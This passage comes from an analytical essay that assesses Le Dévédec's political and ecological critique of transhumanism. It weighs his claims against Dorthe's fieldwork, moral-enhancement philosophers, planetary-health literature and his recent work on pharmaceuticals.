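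He borrows part of his case from the French philosopher Baptiste Morizot. In Morizot's account, modern Westerners treated everything non-human as a thing to use, and so never had to deal with beings that were really different from themselves. He argues that philosophers of hybrids avoid dealing with such beings too, because they accept another being only once it is already mixed with the human. Le Dévédec adds that capitalism also erases the line between nature and culture, to appropriate every form of life.

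The point about capitalism proves little, since people can blur the same line for opposite purposes. Lena Balaud and Antoine Chopot, whom Le Dévédec quotes in a footnote, give him a better reason when they ask whether anyone could still build a deliberate, popular opposition to the damage done by capitalism after dissolving what is specifically human about politics. Only people can organise against the logging of a forest, for example. Morizot is a less certain ally than Le Dévédec suggests. In a discussion of Berlan, La Vie des idées (2022) places Morizot among the thinkers who seek new alliances with non-humans and recognise the blurring of the natural and the social.

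### The technoprogressive reply

Some transhumanists consider themselves ecologists. Technoprogressives want enhancement to serve social progress, and Technoprog has published a "viridian", or green, manifesto of ecological proposals. Le Dévédec claims that even in this branch nobody will ever find a serious challenge to capitalist growth, let alone to technoscientific mastery. As evidence he quotes the manifesto's opening claim that Homo sapiens has probably always dreamed of "mastering" nature, and the hope, at the end of a 2016 book by Roux and Didier Cœurnelle, that humanity's future will one day have no known limit.

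Neither quotation concerns economic growth. The quotation marks around "mastering" are Technoprog's own and may signal distance from the word. Roux discussed growth directly in a 2015 article on degrowth, the movement that wants rich societies to produce and consume less. According to Dorthe, Roux argues that transhumanism and degrowth are compatible and might even need each other. Roux expects 3D printers to replace some mass production with production on demand, and he expects long-lived people to consume less because he thinks consumer society has a weaker hold on people as they age.

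In a technoprogressive article published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the writer similarly answers advocates of degrowth that people can stop being obsessed with technological progress without stopping that progress. The writer adds that some members of the French association support movements against advertising. Roux also keeps some distance from the movement's founders. In a lecture published by EPUdF Auteuil (2023), a Protestant parish in Paris, he says their milieu looks scientistic, very individualist and libertarian from continental Europe.

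Le Dévédec's "never" is therefore too strong about growth, but he is much closer to the truth about mastery. The IEET writer insists that criticising the "will to power" doesn't mean giving up the expansion of human capabilities. Roux hopes that people will one day adjust their brains to feel more empathy and less need for material security, so that they accumulate less. This would be depoliticisation in Le Dévédec's sense, since a society could also change advertising, wages or what companies produce. Dorthe, who has far more sympathy for these activists, similarly thinks they try to adapt present ways of consuming to new constraints rather than risk questioning how people consume.

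### Transhumanists at close range

Dorthe's work is more awkward for Le Dévédec's method, which relies on books and manifestos. Dorthe spent years doing fieldwork inside the French association, interviewing its leaders and following members' discussions. At first he also saw transhumanism and ecology as opposites, because transhumanists refused limits and ecologists respected them. He gave up this view because both camps were internally divided and many transhumanists sincerely supported some form of ecology.

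They also hesitated when he asked about technical solutions. They distrusted proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and doubted that capturing asteroids would make up for exhausted mines. Their recommendations were often so modest that they reminded him more of simple living in a hamlet in the Ardèche, a rural part of southern France, than of an all-powerful cyborg.

He also shows that a famous manifesto can be a poor guide to what members think. In 1999 More wrote an open letter to Mother Nature in which he thanked her for her work, complained about ageing and death, and announced that humans would now amend their own constitution. The letter is a very clear example of deliverance, but Dorthe reports that transhumanists hardly ever refer to it. In 2013 Natasha Vita-More, another pioneer of the movement, told him in an interview that it was pretentious of humans to believe that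 they cause global warming, since "we are just little animals on this big planet." She was wrong about the climate because she underestimated human power.

Dorthe concludes that these activists fear losing control of technology more than they dream of omnipotence. He also explains their neglect of ecology differently from Le Dévédec, who calls it a profound denial that follows from their principles. Dorthe thinks the activists are so absorbed by the technologies they are waiting for, which he calls "absent objects", that they overlook ecological problems.

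In "Sans limites", Le Dévédec cites only one work by Dorthe, a 2014 article written with the bioethicist Johann Roduit, and uses it for a quotation from the philosopher Dominique Bourg, Dorthe's supervisor. Dorthe's thesis would have made it harder for Le Dévédec to generalise, as he does, about "all transhumanist thought". Le Dévédec could reply that he is criticising an ideology, which can influence a society whatever its most active supporters privately feel, but then he needs to show who spreads it. He says that the largest digital companies support the movement, but Dorthe warns that critics often pass too easily from the transhumanist associations to Silicon Valley. The associations are tiny by comparison. A British mailing list that Dorthe describes as one of the main places where transhumanists develop their ideas had 307 members in September 2018.

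The fieldwork does support Le Dévédec's older argument about adaptation. The activists Dorthe met want a public debate about future technologies, but they also expect those technologies to arrive and see their task largely as preparing people for them. Dorthe thinks this sense of urgency undermines the deliberation they call for, so the feeling of being overtaken can depoliticise technology as thoroughly as the hope of mastering the world with it.

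## The third book, the public article and the work on medicines, 2024 to 2026

Le Dévédec published his third book, *Le transhumanisme*, with the Paris academic publisher Presses Universitaires de France in 2024. In an article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, he describes all three of his books as essays that defend a critical perspective. The subtitles of the first two refer to a history of perfectibility and a "political and ecological critique", while HEC Montréal lists the third without a subtitle, as one might title an introduction.

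Stuff republished that article in English in May 2025. It calls Elon Musk Donald Trump's "government efficiency" czar, a job that Trump announced in November 2024 and Musk left at the end of May 2025, so that passage dates from those months. The article has circulated more widely than most of his academic work. The Center for Genetics and Society, a progressive American group that campaigns against heritable genetic modification, reposted its opening. HEC Montréal's *Faut-il améliorer l'être humain afin qu'il soit plus performant ?* (2025), whose title asks whether human beings should be improved so that they perform better, links to the French version. The French title at The Conversation had called the project *néfaste*, or harmful.

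### Spectacle transhumanism

Le Dévédec asks readers to keep their distance from "spectacle transhumanism", by which he seems to mean the sensational promises and forecasts surrounding the movement. One of his examples is the historian Yuval Noah Harari's 2017 forecast that in two or three hundred years the beings that dominate the Earth will differ from us far more than we differ from chimpanzees. Le Dévédec doesn't try to refute this. He thinks the main risk is that such promises will "blind and distract us" from the need for political, social and ecological change, whether or not they come true.

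This lets him criticise transhumanism without predicting what technology will be able to do. Unlike critics who warn that enhancement will soon split humanity in two, he doesn't have to accept its promoters' claims.

But he also opens the article with a different danger, that transhumanists are creating "people perfectly suited to capitalism". A drug can only do this if it works at least a little, whereas the promise of enhancement can distract people even if nothing comes of it. His articles on work deal mostly with drugs and procedures that people already use, and he had some evidence for the argument he made there. He offers no evidence that people who hear about enhancement lose interest in politics. The closest research I would expect him to address is about another technical remedy.

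In a 2016 study, Christine Merk and two colleagues told a group of Germans about a proposal to cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere, then let them pay to offset carbon emissions. People who had learned about the proposal bought more offsets than those who had not. Enhancement may affect people differently, but Le Dévédec can't assume that it distracts them.

Le Dévédec traces the promises to a belief that human beings are deficient. He quotes Didier Cœurnelle and Marc Roux of Technoprog, who call humans "extraordinarily imperfect", and returns to Max More's letter to Mother Nature. In his account, transhumanists add that the pace of modern life has made these old defects worse. They conclude that people must modify themselves or disappear, without having to ask who set that pace.

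His evidence for "or disappear" is a line from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that humanity would almost certainly die out if everyone agreed to reject progress. Moravec's reason, in *Mind Children* (1988), was that a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other accident would sooner or later wipe out a species that had stopped developing. He hoped that people would move their minds into machines, but his warning is about progress in general, which includes things like asteroid defences that a person can support without wanting an implant.

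A low opinion of human beings doesn't have to lead away from politics either. James Madison defended the separation of powers in 1788 by arguing that people are not angels. Such an opinion depoliticises a problem only when it leads to repairing people instead of designing institutions that work with imperfect people.

### Implants, moral drugs and smaller humans

Le Dévédec illustrates that step with AI, violence and climate change. In each case, he thinks transhumanists treat a problem with social causes as a bodily one and propose to fix the body with technology.

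The social problem with AI is what people want machines to do and who should benefit, although Le Dévédec leaves this largely implicit. Transhumanists consider AI's progress inevitable and the brain obsolete, so they recommend augmenting the brain. Musk founded Neuralink hoping that implants would make brains faster and more competitive.

Le Dévédec puts "progress" in quotation marks, and rejects the premise that it is inevitable and that brains must catch up with it. He says nothing else about AI, such as what dangers the systems themselves pose or how governments should regulate them. None of the publications HEC Montréal lists for the last five years has AI in its title. The closest item on the page is the master's thesis on leadership that he co-supervised.

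Le Dévédec is right to challenge the premise, because companies choose to train AI systems and governments could restrict them, so even very fast progress isn't inevitable. But no single worker can make that choice, and she might reasonably want an implant that her society would be better off without. Musk is also an odd example of someone who has renounced politics. He urged American state governors to regulate AI in 2017, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He set up an AI company that same month, so Le Dévédec could fairly doubt how much the pause mattered to him. By May 2025 Neuralink had implanted its device only in people with paralysis, which is treatment rather than enhancement, so the competitive brain was still part of the spectacle.

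On violence, Le Dévédec discusses the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who see few good objections to improving people's morals by biomedical means. He says they want to use drugs to curb a worldwide rise in violence, which they blame on an archaic moral sense.

Persson and Savulescu make a somewhat different argument in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They think evolution fitted people to care about small groups and the near future, while science has given a few individuals the power to kill millions and rich societies the power to wreck the climate. Voters in democracies are reluctant to make sacrifices for strangers or later generations. They therefore want research into moral enhancement as a supplement to moral education, though they doubt moral enhancement will be ready in time. They hope it would make people more willing to support political action, so they don't offer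 it as a replacement for politics.

They are also hard to group with Musk. In 2008 they warned that cognitive enhancement could be dangerous, because cleverer people would invent destructive technologies sooner. Le Dévédec attributes the ideas of a faster brain and a moral drug to "transhumanists", as if both belonged to one programme.

He still has a good objection to them. Voters' psychology is only one reason for weak climate policy, and a drug that made everyone more generous would leave the oil companies' lobbyists in place. Persson and Savulescu also suggested in 2008 that safe moral enhancements should be obligatory, like education. In a democracy, citizens normally control the government. A government that medicated them to make them better voters would reverse this, and Castoriadis's idea of autonomy explains well what is wrong with that.

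The climate case comes from a 2012 article by the philosophers Matthew Liao and Rebecca Roache and the transhumanist researcher Anders Sandberg. They discuss what they call human engineering, such as a drug to make people intolerant to meat and genetic methods to make them smaller so that they consume less. Le Dévédec has used such examples for some time. The publisher's description of *Le mythe de l'humain augmenté* already mentions making humans smaller and chemically neutralising aggression.

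Liao and his co-authors also ask readers to consider human engineering in addition to changes in behaviour, market measures such as carbon taxes, and geoengineering. They want it to be voluntary, perhaps encouraged by tax breaks, and they state that they are not arguing for its adoption. Le Dévédec leaves all this out, so his readers could easily mistake a philosophical exploration for a plan.

He is right about the cause, however. An average American is responsible for roughly seven times as much carbon dioxide as an average Indian, a gap far too large for body size to explain. Emissions depend far more on how people travel, heat their homes and produce electricity than on how tall they are. A government that wanted its citizens to eat less meat could start with farm subsidies, which are much easier to change than people's immune systems.

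### Change society or adapt people

Le Dévédec ends the article by arguing that either society changes its political direction and its relationship with living beings, or people adapt "with the help of technology and human engineering" to ever worse conditions. He recommends the first and names degrowth, political ecology and ecofeminism as guides.

People have other options, such as planting shade trees and building flood defences to adapt their surroundings instead of their bodies. A city that does this has made a political decision about adaptation. Some adaptation is unavoidable, because past emissions would leave the planet warmer even if capitalism ended tomorrow. And a student can take a prescribed stimulant while campaigning for a lighter course load.

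Le Dévédec could answer that money and attention are limited, and that remedies sold by companies will crowd out reforms. That is plausible where a company profits from the remedy and nobody profits from the reform. But this answer makes the choice a matter of priorities, so he would have to compare particular remedies with particular reforms, which he rarely does.

### Planetary health

He came closer to such a comparison in his work with Pierre-Marie David, a researcher in the pharmacy faculty at Université de Montréal. The two had already written about "preparedness" for epidemics, and during the Covid-19 pandemic they worked with the sociologist Anouck Alary. *Pandemics in the age of the Anthropocene* (David, Le Dévédec and Alary, 2021) criticises "Planetary Health", an approach to public health that the Rockefeller Foundation and the medical journal The Lancet launched in 2014. Its founders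 defined planetary health as the health of human civilisation and the natural systems it depends on.

David and colleagues approve of much of this. They credit the founders with placing humans within nature and treating the health of future generations as a matter of justice. They acknowledge that people use "planetary health" for very different ideas, including Marxist and ecofeminist ones, and they limit their criticism to the founding texts and the foundation's own literature. Le Dévédec should have limited his claims about transhumanists in the same way.

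Their main objection concerns the Anthropocene. The founding report of 2015 relies on nine "planetary boundaries", measurable limits on climate change, water use and the like, within which humanity can develop safely. David and colleagues argue that this makes humanity as a whole responsible and hides large differences between people. They prefer the term Capitalocene and support it with figures from the historian Christophe Bonneuil. By 1950, North America and Western Europe had produced nearly three-quarters of all greenhouse gases emitted since 1750. Over about three centuries, the world's population grew tenfold while capital grew 134-fold.

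The figures show clearly that responsibility is unequal. They are weaker evidence about the role of capitalism in particular, since capital grew together with the burning of coal and oil, and communist governments burned plenty of both. The planetary boundaries are compatible with either name. Measuring how much carbon the atmosphere can take doesn't determine who must stop emitting it, but citizens need that measurement before they can argue the question.

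The authors then object to the remedies. Judith Rodin, who was president of the Rockefeller Foundation, described the choice as one between "an age of extinction or an age of resilience". For David and colleagues, resilience means preparing people for shocks while leaving the causes alone, much as enhancement prepares workers for a pace that nobody questions. (Le Dévédec's own choice in 2025 is just as stark as Rodin's.)

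Pandemic bonds are their best example. The World Bank developed these in 2017 with two reinsurance companies, Swiss Re and Munich Re. Investors earned premiums of 11.5% or 6.9%, and would lose some or all of their money to affected countries if an epidemic met criteria set in advance. When Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018, the bonds paid nothing, because the contract also required at least 20 deaths in a second country. David and colleagues object that a financial formula had replaced collective deliberation. The World Bank also had a cash fund that officials could release at their discretion, and they used it for this outbreak, which supports the authors' preference for judgement over formulas. But because officials rather than citizens made that decision, it is only a small step towards the democratic health policy that David and colleagues want.

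They are less convincing about malaria. Target Malaria, a research group with $75 million from the Gates Foundation, is developing mosquitoes with a "gene drive", a genetic change that nearly all their offspring inherit. David and colleagues treat this as another attempt to master life, and quote critics who say such projects draw attention away from national health services. But malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children, and a country can build clinics and control mosquitoes at the same time. They are more convincing about consent, because a gene drive can spread across borders and may reach a village that refused it, and no one has a good procedure for asking everybody concerned.

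### From enhancement to ordinary medicines

David and Le Dévédec returned to these themes in "Pharmaceuticals in the Capitalocene", which The Journal of Peasant Studies put online in 2026. The journal covers farming and rural politics, but it also published a long two-part essay on the Capitalocene by Jason W. Moore, the American historian who did most to popularise the idea.

Their subtitle refers to "the metabolic exploitation of life and bodies in the capitalist world-ecology", and most of this vocabulary comes from Marxist ecology. Marx used "metabolism" to mean the exchange of matter between people and nature. Capitalist farming disturbed this exchange by sending food to the cities without returning the nutrients to the soil, a disruption that later Marxists called the metabolic rift. Metabolic exploitation would then extend Marx's idea of surplus value from labour to the processes that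 keep living things alive. Heparin, a common drug against blood clots, could be an example, since manufacturers extract it from the intestines of slaughtered pigs.

"World-ecology" is Moore's term for capitalism as a way of organising nature, humans included, rather than an economy that acts on nature from outside. Moore (2017), in *Metabolic rift or metabolic shift?*, criticises metabolic rift theory but wants to keep its dialectical core, and looks for a "post-Cartesian" history that does not start by separating society from nature. Bergamo (2023), in *Pandemic Capitalism*, contrasts the two schools and finds that they differ mainly over what society and nature are.

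Le Dévédec's adoption of the language of world-ecology moves him towards a school that distrusts the distinction between nature and culture. He had defended that distinction against the posthumanists a few years earlier. His own, more complicated version of the distinction is not far from Moore's dialectics, so he might reconcile the two positions, but he would still need to explain why only humans can bear political responsibility.

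David probably contributed a good deal to the change of subject. Collin and David (2016), in *Vers une pharmaceuticalisation de la société ?*, had already examined medicines as a social object. Pharmaceuticalisation is the process by which people come to see more and more conditions as reasons to take a drug. The idea covers the sick as well as the healthy, so it extends Le Dévédec's work beyond enhancement. A doctor who prescribes an antidepressant to someone exhausted by overwork is treating an illness, but the prescription can still depoliticise the overwork if nobody then asks about the person's working hours.

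Ordinary medicines are also a harder test for him than smart drugs, because many people would need them to survive in any society. A critic of medicines has to distinguish treating a disease from making bad conditions bearable, and the same drug can do both. Antibiotics cure infections, but farmers have also given them to healthy animals to speed up growth and prevent disease in crowded barns. This use adapts the animal to the farm, and it produces resistant bacteria that can infect people. The European Union banned antibiotics as growth promoters in 2006, and farmers there had to change how they raised animals instead.
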